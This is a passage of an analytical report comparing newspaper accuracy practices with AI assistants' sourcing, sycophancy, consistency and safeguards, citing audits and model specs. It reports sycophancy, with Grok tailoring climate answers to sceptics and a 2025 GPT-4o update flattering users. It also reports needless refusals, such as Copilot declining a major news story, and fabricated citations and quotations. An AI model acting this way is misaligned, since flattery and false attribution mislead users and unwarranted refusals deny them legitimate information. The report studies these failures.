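1. **Does the page exist?** Open the link. Record separately whether it leads to the page, to a home page or a list of search results, to a paywall, or to nothing. If the page is missing, look for it in a web archive, because a publisher may have deleted it. Gemini gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK links to NRK articles that had never existed, and NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed them.
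2. **Does it say this?** Find the passage that supports the claim, with the same limits and the same degree of certainty. Compare quotations word for word and check the speaker. If a quotation matters, compare it with a recording or transcript as well, since the article could be wrong, as with Trudeau.
3. **Who is behind it?** Find out who publishes and pays for the site, then trace the claim itself to whoever first made it. This could be an official, a company, a news agency or a reporter who was there. Finally, check whether the answer tells the user.

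The last check takes the most judgement. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF found that Perplexity credited it with reports that came almost entirely from news agencies. If an answer cites five outlets that all printed the same agency report, the auditor should count one source. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with a finding about wildfires that came from a researcher at Imperial College London. Half of Gemini's sources for an answer about the chipmaker Nvidia were Nvidia's own pages, and the journalist who graded the answer thought it read like a press release.

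At the second step, the auditor should read every page linked in the answer before marking a claim as unsupported. A study from Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, NPR reported. Google replied that its summaries sometimes draw on several pages. If a different linked page supports the claim, the citation is still a fault, because the user will look in the wrong place, but it's a smaller fault than having no support.

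Auditors should report the results of each step separately. In an invented example, an auditor takes one linked claim from each of 200 answers. The linked page exists for 190 claims and supports 169, but the answer makes clear who is behind the information for only 110 of those 169. The success rate would be 95% if the auditor only opened the links, about 85% if they also read the pages, and 55% on the full test, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. Better search might do little for the 59 claims that failed only the last step, because the pages were real and the assistant had used them accurately.

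The same checks work on a newspaper. The auditor can search press releases and agency reports for sentences that match the story, as Lewis and colleagues did, and ask the people quoted for any recordings they have.

### How much of this comes from the press

AI assistants, like newspapers, rely on weak sources and get quotations wrong, but it is unknown whether they do so more often. Researchers could compare their sourcing by tracing a few hundred AI answers and a few hundred news stories on the same events back to their origins and counting how many rely mainly on a press release or an official, but nobody seems to have done this.

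Newspapers and AI assistants both rely on weak sources when independent reporting is scarce. A county newspaper with five journalists prints the water authority's version of events because nobody has time to check it, and an assistant repeats that version because its search finds little else. Partisan sites benefit from the same shortage. But assistants also miss good reporting because a publisher has blocked them or because their search favours English, problems that a reporter in Delhi doesn't have. False quotations mostly have different causes in journalism and in assistants. Reporters mishear, tidy up and very occasionally lie, whereas a model can alter a sentence it has just retrieved.

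The newspaper rule of finding a second source helps an assistant only if that source is independent. A program that counts links would pass the answer about filters, which cites a press release and a story based on it. Paying publishers for access may not be enough to prevent citation errors either, since the Tow Center found that licensing deals did not guarantee accurate citations.

Checking quotations should be easier for an assistant than for a newsroom. The retrieved page is already in the model's input, so a program could compare every quotation with it, character by character, before the user sees the answer. Such a check would have caught both false quotations in Perplexity's answer about the Birmingham strike. But it would have missed Trudeau's "stupid trade war" if the article that ChatGPT retrieved had already misquoted him.

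## Failures found only in the press or only in assistants

Some of the best-known faults of the press come from choosing what to cover, which happens before any of the failures discussed so far. In the invented county, the news editor had to choose the nitrate study over a burglary trial and a school board quarrel. An assistant seldom has to make this choice, because the user chooses the subject by asking a question.

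Because an assistant answers one person at a time, it can have other faults that a printed story cannot. It can change its answer to suit the person asking, or give two people different answers for no reason.

### Faults in choosing what to publish

News outlets race for scoops because they compete over when to publish. *The Thirst to Be First* (Lewis and Cushion, 2009), a study of Britain's two main 24-hour news channels, found that breaking stories were less well informed than ordinary ones and contained less independent reporting. Being first may not bring much reward. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2020) traced everything that French news outlets put online in 2013 and found that a quarter of the stories appeared on another site in under four minutes.

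Editors choose dramatic and negative stories partly because readers do. *Negativity Drives Online News Consumption* (Robertson et al., 2023) analysed about 105,000 headlines that the website Upworthy had tested on randomly assigned visitors. For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. The gain is small (a rate of 1.50% would become about 1.53%), but an editor who pursues it will choose negative wording many times a day.

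The press covers elections as contests because news has to be new. Poll results change every few days, while a candidate's tax plan may stay the same for months. Thomas Patterson of Harvard University found that 42% of major American outlets' coverage of the 2016 presidential election was about the horse race, meaning who was ahead and why, and only 10% was about policy.

Trading favourable coverage for access is a failure that comes from newsgathering, since reporters depend on people who can choose whom to talk to. In *Persona Non Grata?* (2016), Shani and Westphal found that chief executives distanced themselves from journalists who had blamed a company's poor results on its leaders, even when the company was not their own. Journalists who lost contact this way tended to write less critically afterwards.

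Reporters follow one another partly because their editors compare stories. Timothy Crouse's *The Boys on the Bus* (1973) describes reporters on the 1972 presidential campaign asking Walter Mears of the Associated Press how he would open his story. If their own stories opened differently, their editors would want to know why.

### What changes when the user picks the subject

When assistants answer narrow questions, they mostly avoid the faults that come from choosing which stories to cover. A parent who asks about filters gets an answer even on a day when no editor would print one. The assistant also doesn't need to publish before its rivals or stay on good terms with press officers. But it can still answer before anyone knows the facts, as Grok did after the Kirk shooting.

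Assistants only partly escape the press's choices about what to cover, because those choices determine much of what an assistant can find. Someone who asks how the election is going, for example, will get an answer that draws on coverage full of polls.

Many chatbot users ask "What's in the news today?", according to the Reuters Institute's survey, which lets the assistant choose the stories. Nobody seems to have measured whether the resulting lists are as gloomy as a front page, or as full of polls. An auditor could ask an assistant for the day's news every morning for a month, mix the items with those from several front pages, and have people sort them by subject and tone without knowing the source.

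Daily briefings go further, because the user doesn't ask anything. OpenAI's Pulse, introduced in September 2025, does research overnight and presents a set of short items in the morning, based partly on the user's past chats. A company that tunes such a briefing to what people open should expect the preference for bad news that Robertson and colleagues found in headlines. Testing this prediction would require the company's data.

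Assistants have a smaller say in the subject, through their follow-up questions. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 audit of shopping advice, put 117 real product questions to consumer chatbots three times each. Among answers that recommended a product, 82% of ChatGPT's and 94% of Gemini's also asked a question to narrow the choice. A good shop assistant would do the same, but a chatbot that offers the latest polls to someone who asked about a candidate's tax plan is steering them towards the contest.

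### Advertisers and publishers

An assistant doesn't have to stay on good terms with a press office, but the company that runs it may depend on advertisers. ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. By late August the ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that by October 21 more than 100,000 advertisers had used the ads, which were available in 89 countries. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of countries at 83.

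*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared AI companies' advertising policies as of May. OpenAI's policy was to label ads, put them below the answer and not let them influence it. Google's AI Overviews and Microsoft's Copilot also carried ads, while Claude did not.

Models will promote a sponsor if their instructions encourage it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much after the operator's instructions mildly encouraged it. The experiment doesn't show whether any company does this. An outsider could look for influence by asking the same questions before and after a firm starts to advertise and counting how often the answers name it. Asking about competitors that haven't started to advertise would show how much the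 answers change without advertising.

Licensing deals look more like the old trade of favorable coverage for access. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI has a deal covering Politico and Business Insider, and that both OpenAI and Google pay for live access to Reddit. A publisher that can withdraw its articles has some leverage over a company that relies on them. Whether this makes the company's assistant less critical of the publisher is an open question.

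### Do models follow one another?

Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, though they don't work alongside each other like reporters on a press bus. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put open-ended questions to 25 models, 50 times each. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, compared how similar AI models' answers are with how similar people's answers are. They gave 390 prompts in 13 languages to 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and scored how close in meaning the answers were, with 1 as the maximum. Answers from two different models averaged 0.750, compared with 0.657 for answers from two different people. The models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque.

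Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that much of the similarity in the 2025 paper comes from answering the same prompt. Two answers about filters will both mention nitrate and tap water even if they disagree. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20–32% still scored above the level that the 2025 paper had treated as convergence. This objection weakens the comparison with people less, because they answered the same prompts as the models. But the people's answers were only about a quarter as long, and Davey and colleagues checked for the effect of length in repeated answers from one model, not in answers from different models.

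The models' specific recommendations are much less alike. In the shopping audit, ChatGPT and Gemini recommended mostly different products and shared only 5.4% of the websites they cited.

For news, the important question is whether different assistants make the same mistakes. Three of the four assistants in the EBU study named the wrong pope, so a user who checked one against another could easily have been wrongly reassured. A multiple-choice test like the one by Suzgun and colleagues could measure how often assistants share errors. If two models both get a five-option question wrong and each pick at random among the four wrong options, they should agree 25% of the time. A much higher rate would mean that a second assistant is a poor check on the first. A group of people should take the test too, for comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

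### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy can lead an assistant to give each user a different account of the same events, tailored to please that user. A newspaper can flatter its readers as a group, but it can't print a different story for each subscriber.

Timoneda (2026) tested this in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* with 7,500 conversations. In each, a simulated user revealed an opinion while chatting with one of six systems, then asked a question. The topics included whether pineapple belongs on pizza, where agreeing with the user does no harm, and climate change, where the evidence should decide the answer. Two language models scored each answer from 0 to 10. On climate, a 10 meant that the answer matched the scientific consensus.

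| System | Pizza: shift between a user who dislikes pineapple and one who likes it | Climate: score with a strong sceptic | Climate: score with a user who strongly accepts the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 8.7 | 6.78 | 8.35 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 7.6 | 9.47 | 10.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 6.7 | 9.97 | 10.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.1 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.8 | 9.82 | 9.94 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.4 | 9.97 | 10.00 |

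All six assistants adopted the user's taste in pizza to some degree, but five barely changed their answers on climate. Grok sided outright with the sceptic in 22% of its answers to one group of sceptics and 31% of its answers to the other. Sycophancy can't fully explain Grok's result, because users who accepted the evidence also got lower-scoring answers than users who had revealed no opinion (9.64).

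Users' politics can also affect whether an assistant takes a position. On abortion, Claude took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Gemma avoided taking a position on climate in nearly half of its answers to sceptics, and the scores in the table leave out those answers.

An assistant may move towards a user's view because of the user's arguments rather than out of sycophancy. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, gave five models arguments for one side of 30 disputed topics. In one version of the test, Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to 10% of the questions without arguments and 43% with them. Arguments from a different question changed the answers less, so the models were responding at least partly to the content. An auditor testing for sycophancy should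 therefore have the user state an opinion without giving reasons.

### Sources that depend on the user's politics

Some assistants keep notes about their users and consult them in later conversations, so a political opinion a user shares in March could affect an answer in October. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested the effect of one such note. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the US midterms. Hagar changed only the note, and the models chose what to cite from the same ten search results each time.

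A note identifying the user as a Republican moved the first three citations politically to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. A note about a Democrat moved them slightly to the left, though that shift could have been chance. A note about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

The most worrying note described a user who distrusted mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. Given this note, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing a false or conspiratorial claim in 54% of its answers, up from 24% without a note. The three OpenAI models never cited one. A model may cite such an article to reject it, so the 54% doesn't measure how often Claude endorsed these claims. Hagar used purpose-built research software, and the commercial products may store and use their notes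 differently.

Evidence from ordinary products is harder to interpret. In one example from the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*, broadcasters asked whether Trump was starting a trade war. ChatGPT told a Canadian broadcaster that the main targets were Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity told a Belgian one that the main target was the European Union. Each answer may have suited its audience, but the answers came from different assistants, so the audience may not explain the difference.

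In *Consistency AI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models to list facts on 15 topics for 100 invented people. The lists for different people had average similarity scores between 0.79 and 0.91, depending on the model. It is hard to tell how much of the remaining difference came from tailoring, since a person who asks twice will also get somewhat different lists.

### The same question, asked again or in other words

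Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and the search results behind an answer can change between requests. *Ask Again* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity by repeating requests for lists. Two runs of the same request put different items first 32% of the time. In about four in ten of those cases, both lists included both top items, but in a different order.

Answers that explain settled facts vary less:

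- *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) found both models highly consistent on 15 questions about bird flu, which the researchers asked 30 times each and in five other wordings.
- *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions about online safety to five models ten times. Depending on the model, 90–97% of the questions got consistent answers.

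Even good answers sometimes conflict. In the online safety test, two answers from Claude scored at least 9 for quality but differed on whether a secure web connection guarantees two things or only one. Search can also make answers less consistent. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), chat products answered 15% of questions about social bias inconsistently without search and 21% with it, but they were more consistent with search on a different set of safety questions.

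An assistant's position can also change with the wording of a question. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of policy questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models and 4.2% for three commercial ones. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs, and the other two commercial models did so in less than 1%.

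These answers were opinions about policy, and loaded terms carry some meaning of their own, so a change of emphasis might be reasonable. A reversal is much harder to defend. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that even cosmetic edits changed which pages Google's AI tools retrieved, and therefore what the tools wrote.

### One reader per mistake

Suppose 10,000 people read the newspaper's claim that filters halve nitrate. Five of them are water chemists who notice that it omits the six-month condition, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of writing to the paper. The chance that at least one writes is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A single letter would be enough to report the error on behalf of all 10,000 readers.

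If an assistant makes the same mistake in private answers to 10,000 parents, hardly any water chemists will see it. The chance of an informed complaint is therefore close to zero, even though just as many people have read the mistake. If a parent does complain, nobody can tell from that one conversation whether anyone else got the same answer.

Sycophancy makes errors even harder to detect, because the people who receive them are those least likely to object. Grok gave its weakest climate answers to sceptics. A climate scientist asking the same question would probably have got a better answer. If a newspaper had published the weak answer, both the sceptics and the scientist would have read it.

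Variation between answers can also hide a mistake. A parent who gets a wrong answer may ask a neighbour to check, and the neighbour's assistant may get it right. Each could reasonably conclude that the other had misread. An auditor who asks only once may also miss the mistake. If an assistant makes a certain mistake in 5% of its answers to a question, the auditor needs to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing that question for five kinds of user and two wordings would take 590 answers.

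Private mistakes do less damage in that they reach fewer people. An assistant that is wrong 5% of the time misleads about 500 of the 10,000 parents, whereas the newspaper's mistake reached every reader.

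## Safeguards that act before an answer is given

A wrong answer from an assistant usually reaches one person, who has little reason to doubt it. Companies can't count on users to report mistakes, so they have more reason than newspapers to prevent them. Newsrooms prevent mistakes in five main ways: written standards, attribution, a second source, a check by someone other than the writer, and holding a story until someone confirms the facts.

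Journalists trust these practices, but there is little evidence of how well they work. A search found no study comparing a newsroom's errors before and after it adopted one of them. The American newspapers in Maier's accuracy audit presumably used all five to some extent. Sources still found factual errors in 48% of stories, though it is unknown what the figure would have been without the practices.

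### Written standards

A written code settles in advance how reporters should treat an unproven claim or a fringe view, so the decision doesn't depend on who is working that day. It can address any of the four failures but is especially useful against false balance, where reporters have to judge how much space each side deserves. The best sign that a written rule can change a newsroom is that National Public Radio's corrections rose steeply after it adopted a stricter corrections policy. But most American editors and reporters believed that a correction "always" followed a detected error, while few errors were corrected, so a rule probably needs somebody to enforce it.

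For assistants, the nearest thing to a newsroom code is the *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit*. Its four requirements are that an answer be accurate, give the necessary context, separate opinion from fact, and show where its information comes from. The toolkit doesn't bind AI companies, which write their own rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026).

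| | EBU toolkit | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Support every key claim with a source users can check, and disclose partisan ones | Use reliable sources, with citations "when appropriate" | Separate guidelines may cover how to weigh search results |
| Uncertainty | Convey how certain each claim is | Express uncertainty, as a default that context can change | Admit a lack of knowledge, and sound neither more nor less sure than is justified |
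| Contested questions | Include the important views and show how strong each is | Give views attention in proportion to their acceptance and evidence | Offer balanced perspectives where relevant, and don't be vague to avoid controversy |
| Refusing a legitimate news question | A failure | Avoiding a topic because it is controversial is "a form of agenda" | Never automatically the safe choice |

The OpenAI column describes the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. The company added rules for teenagers that December, according to its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). In comments to NPR in August 2026, OpenAI was still quoting the sentence about reliable sources.

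The clearest difference is over sources. An answer about water filters with no link would fail the toolkit's test but might pass OpenAI's. On contested questions, OpenAI comes close to the standard of due weight, except that it weighs a view by both how many people accept it and how much evidence supports it. These can conflict when many people accept a claim with almost no evidence. Anthropic wants Claude to follow the evidence even when official scientific bodies disagree. That could help Claude correct an outdated official figure, but it could also lead Claude to overrule experts because of its own mistake.

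OpenAI's rules also differ in how easily a user can change them. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only explicit instructions can override the rules on truthfulness and objectivity, while hints in the conversation can override a "guideline". *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists expressing uncertainty as a guideline. If it still is one, the assistant could drop the word "probably" for a user who seems to like brisk answers, even if the user never asked it to.

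### From written rule to trained habit

A model has to learn a code of standards through training, rather than by reading it as a reporter can. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses the constitution to create training data and to rank responses. In general, to create training data, a model writes sample conversations that follow the rules, such as an answer about filters that keeps the six-month condition, and the next model learns to predict them. To rank responses, a model replaces the human raters and chooses the answer that better fits the rules.

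Neither method guarantees that the finished model will follow the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that training can lag behind the rules or accidentally teach behavior that contradicts them, and that it can't cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently on a new kind of question.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests whether its models follow its rules. The test has 596 short conversations covering 225 rules. A grading model reads the rules, the conversation and a note on what compliance would mean in that case, then scores the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%.

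The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the highest score. Its small lead over GPT-5.4 Thinking could be due to chance, but a model that applies a rule wrongly in its replies may well make the same error when grading them. To reduce this risk, OpenAI's researchers compared the grader's verdicts with human labels on sample replies and reviewed the disagreements.

The test also has fewer than three conversations per rule. A model that broke a rule in a fifth of its answers would pass three conversations in a row about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Guo and Wolfe describe the test as low-resolution for this reason. An auditor checking one rule, such as naming the source of a contested claim, needs a few hundred questions on that rule alone.

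Once a company has trained a model on its rules, the rules add almost nothing to the cost of each answer. The larger risk is that a rule teaches the model the wrong lesson. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help might learn that protecting itself matters more than helping the user. A strict rule about hedging could plausibly go wrong in the same way. Anthropic therefore prefers to train judgment, though it acknowledges in its constitution that clear rules make violations easier to identify. Relying on judgment is thus a considerable drawback for auditors.

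### Attributing contested claims

Attributing claims to sources is a generalist reporter's main protection against writing with authority about subjects they don't know well. Newsrooms have no direct evidence that fewer readers are misled as a result, and misquotation is common enough that naming a source doesn't guarantee the claim is accurate.

An assistant can name the source in the answer itself, since few users open the links. In an experiment by NPR and NewsGuard, someone asked ChatGPT how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president. It replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. A reader learns more from this reply than from the number and a link.

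Attribution also gives a model new ways to be wrong. The toolkit has several examples:

- Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, although the opinion wasn't SVT's.
- ChatGPT gave a Ukrainian minister's words to President Zelensky, although the article it cited named the minister.
- Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on Zelensky's clothes without mentioning that he was a cousin of the US vice president.

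In the last case, the attribution needed to include the speaker's connection to the story. For the filter answer, "according to the water authority, which supplies the water" would be enough.

The main drawback of attribution is that it makes answers longer, and companies can easily overdo it. Perplexity attached 19 links to one answer about an earthquake but referred to only three of them. Attributing settled facts would also mislead, because "according to scientists, the climate is warming" can sound like one side of an argument. The rule should therefore apply to contested claims, which the model has to be able to recognise.

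### A second source

Newsrooms ask for a second source to guard against weak sources and haste. Reich and Godler found that reporters cross-check less when time is short, which shows that cross-checking takes time but not how many errors it prevents. It also fails easily, because several sources can rely on the same report. For example, national outlets repeated NPR's false report that Gabrielle Giffords had died, so a reader could have counted several sources for it.

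An assistant can cite its own output as a source. When asked why Donald Trump wanted to buy Greenland, Gemini supported a claim by linking to a shared Gemini conversation, according to the toolkit. A program that looks for a second source would therefore have to trace each page to whoever first made the claim.

The program would also have to treat a source that doesn't mention a claim as neither confirming nor denying it. When Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian news site about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, it concluded that, according to the site, he had not.

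Extra searches take seconds and some computing time, but the larger problem comes when no second source exists. Suppose people ask 100 questions about the invented county, and only 30 have answers from two independent sources. A strict rule requiring two sources would leave 70 unanswered. A milder rule would let the assistant answer all 100, but for those 70 it would say that the information comes from a single source and name it, as newspapers often do.

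For some questions, one carefully maintained source is better than two ordinary ones. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude would use voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works (Twin Cities News Talk, *Anthropic To Add Voter Data To Claude AI Before Midterms*, 2026). The share of US conversations with Claude about elections and voting rose from about 0.5% in one week before the announcement (Anthropic, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026) to more than 5% on Election Day (Anthropic, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

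The company concluded that its safeguards had pointed people to reliable sources, but this is its own assessment, and a link to a reliable source doesn't make the answer above it correct. Gardner's researchers, who found that a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, could settle the matter by repeating their questions with and without the new data.

### Labels on sources

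In May 2026 NewsGuard announced that its reliability ratings "now appear" in ChatGPT and Gemini. The ratings come from NewsGuard's paid browser extension, so only subscribers see them. When ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS, for example, the extension labels the link with a score of 15 out of 100 and advice to proceed with maximum caution.

The label is convenient because it warns users without their having to open the page. But it appears after the model has already used TASS to write the answer, and the answer's wording stays the same. A score for a whole site is also only a rough guide to the reliability of a single claim. TASS may be a good source for what the Russian government announced, and a site with a high score can still get a number wrong. A search found no published test of whether the labels change what users believe.

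The extension also can't warn about a new site until someone has rated it. Novaknown reports that the partisan Alaska Independent registered its website on May 30, less than three weeks after the announcement. Labels would matter most when an answer relies on one such site. In NewsGuard's audit of election answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text 7.7% of the time.

Using the ratings earlier, to decide which pages the model reads, would be a stronger safeguard. NewsGuard does this in its own chatbot, which draws only on the roughly 12,000 sites, out of more than 36,000 sources, that the company rates as generally reliable. This approach could exclude a small site that has the only report on a county's water. It also gives one company considerable influence over what users can learn, and NewsGuard has made mistakes. In 2019 it withdrew its "unreliable" rating of the British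 site MailOnline after accepting that it had been wrong on some points.

### Checking by someone other than the writer

An editor or fact-checker can catch misreadings, altered quotations and missing conditions only if they have the source. The editor in the invented county who reads only the reporter's 700 words can't know that the study mentioned six months. Jayson Blair's editors at the New York Times similarly couldn't tell from the page that the tobacco fields in his stories were imaginary.

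People can't check an assistant's answers one by one. If a company's assistant gave a million news answers a day and an editor spent two minutes on each, the company would need editors to work more than 4,000 eight-hour shifts every day. A program can easily compare quotations with the retrieved page, but another model would have to do any check that requires understanding.

How much a second model helps as a checker depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose an assistant writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them with a serious mistake. An independent checker that catches 80% of mistakes would catch 80 of them. A copy of the model that wrote the answers would catch fewer if 70 of the mistakes came from something both copies absorbed in training, such as the false belief that any filter halves nitrate. If the copy caught 10% of those 70 and 80% of the other 30, it would catch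 31 in total. If each checker also wrongly flagged 5% of the 900 good answers, each would produce 45 false alarms.

| | Independent checker | Copy of the writer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes caught | 80 | 31 |
| Mistakes that reach users | 20 | 69 |
| Good answers wrongly flagged | 45 | 45 |
| Share of flagged answers with a real mistake | 64% | 41% |

The copy costs as much to run and delays as many good answers, but it lets through more than three times as many mistakes. Adding another copy would catch few of the 63 shared mistakes that remain. A model from a different company should catch more of them, though perhaps not many more, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

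Giving the checker better information may matter more than changing the model. Stanford Cyber Policy Center describes a study led by Matthew DeVerna that tested 15 models from four companies. The researchers gave the models more than 6,000 political claims that PolitiFact had checked over 18 years, and asked which of its six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", each claim had received. They scored the models with macro F1, which measures performance on each rating separately and averages the results, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common rating. A perfect score is 1.

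The models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 when they answered from memory. Reasoning before answering added only 0.06 on average, and web search helped OpenAI's models more than Google's. The models then received the most relevant entries from a purpose-built database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles. The best arrangement scored 0.90 with the summaries, up from 0.27 without them.

This is strong evidence that models can use a good source when they have one. However, the database presumably included PolitiFact's articles on the claims in the test, so the task was close to looking up an existing verdict. No such verdict exists when a fake video first appears. Somebody also has to pay people to write the fact checks and keep the database current across many subjects.

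A search found no published test of a second model that checks an assistant's news answers before users see them. Models have a mixed record as graders in research. The three that Suzgun and colleagues used often disagreed, but the one that Belem and colleagues used compared well with human raters.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again usually produces a better answer. That is one expert's experience, but it would be easy to test. A company could take 1,000 answers with known mistakes and have the same model recheck some from memory and some with the source pages open, then have another company's model do the same. It should also count the good answers that each checker makes worse. A check takes roughly one more model run, and users wait longer because the assistant can't show any of its answer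 until the checker has finished.

### Holding the answer

Newsrooms hold stories until they can confirm them. The false reports in 2011 that Gabrielle Giffords had died show what can happen when they don't. The benefit of holding stories is hard to measure, though, because nobody counts the false ones that editors held back. An assistant can't delay its answer until a claim is confirmed, but it can tell the user that the claim is unconfirmed.

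An assistant that can't confirm a claim has to say so before it gives the details. NPR describes asking Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. The chatbot attributed the claim to the magazine Le Point, which had never reported it, and set out the details. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A newspaper that printed the rumour would still have published it, even if it raised doubts in the last column.

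Companies can also withhold the AI answer. After NPR sent Microsoft the questions on which Bing's AI summaries had failed, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. That prevents a false summary but leaves the user with only the ordinary search results, some of which may repeat the falsehood.

### Are assistants publishers?

Some people object that newsroom rules don't suit assistants, because assistants are not publishers. A newspaper decides what to print, while an assistant replies to a question somebody chose to ask, and the user can always ask another. Askell and colleagues compare a good assistant to a friend who has a doctor's or lawyer's knowledge and speaks frankly, and they don't want it to hedge everything or refuse whenever it is in doubt. On this view, an assistant that behaved like a cautious editor would often refuse to answer.

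Chatbots once commonly refused to answer. In NewsGuard's first audit of ten chatbots, 90 of 300 responses repeated a false story, 122 debunked it and 88 gave no answer, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation*. So 42% of the 212 answers were false. If the chatbots had answered the other 88 questions with the same accuracy, they would have repeated about 37 more falsehoods and debunked about 51 more. Refusing may therefore have prevented more good answers than bad ones, although the chatbots may have been refusing the hardest questions.

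Answering every question has drawbacks too. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok credibility study shows Google misleads less* reports on a later audit in which chatbots answered every news question and the share of false answers had doubled.

An assistant also differs from a friend in scale, because the same mistake about filters can mislead many families instead of one. The constitution asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same message and to choose the best reply for all of them, which is much closer to how an editor thinks about readers. A wrong answer affects a parent with an old filter in the same way whether or not the law treats the company as a publisher.

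Most of the five practices don't require refusals. Attribution adds a few words, and an independent check, when it works, replaces a wrong sentence with a right one. Only a strict second-source rule or a badly designed hold would leave many users without an answer, and a company can reserve those for questions where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

The toolkit already counts needless refusal as a fault. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about a doctor accused of abusing patients, one of Norway's biggest news stories, Copilot declined to answer because the subject was "off-limits". An audit should count that refusal against Copilot and report it separately from the false answers.

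## Safeguards that act after an error

Even an AI company that checks its answers carefully will give some wrong ones. Newspapers deal with published mistakes through printed corrections, readers' complaints, outside review and, as a last resort, the threat of a libel suit. None has worked especially well for the press, but some could work better for AI companies, which often have a record of who asked what.

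### Correction notices and company reports

A useful correction gives the wrong statement, the right one and the date of the original story, so that readers can tell whether they saw that story. Many newspaper corrections omit some of this. The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* (2007) describes a study by Michael Bugeja and Jane Peterson of Iowa State University, who examined 600 corrections from 70 newspapers. Only 30% gave the date of the error. Very few explained how it happened, and almost none described how the paper would prevent another. The corrections came from a website's collection and may not be typical, though a 1986 study had found many of the same problems.

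No leading AI company appears to publish a running list of factual mistakes that its assistant has made, but companies occasionally publish reports on faulty releases. The best known is OpenAI's account of an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, which led ChatGPT to flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published a detailed explanation on May 2. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead.

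| | Newspaper corrections | OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| When the fault occurred | Given in 30% of the Iowa State sample | Given |
| The wrong statement and the right one | Usually given | Not given, only the kinds of behaviour |
| The cause | Rarely given | Given, as far as OpenAI knew it |
| Steps to prevent another | Almost never given | Given, including making behaviour problems a reason to block a release |

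OpenAI's account is much more useful than a newspaper correction for understanding why the fault happened. But it doesn't identify which answers were bad, so it is less useful to someone whom ChatGPT had encouraged to quit a job that weekend. Users were mocking the update in public before OpenAI withdrew it, so the account is weak evidence that the company would disclose a fault nobody had noticed.

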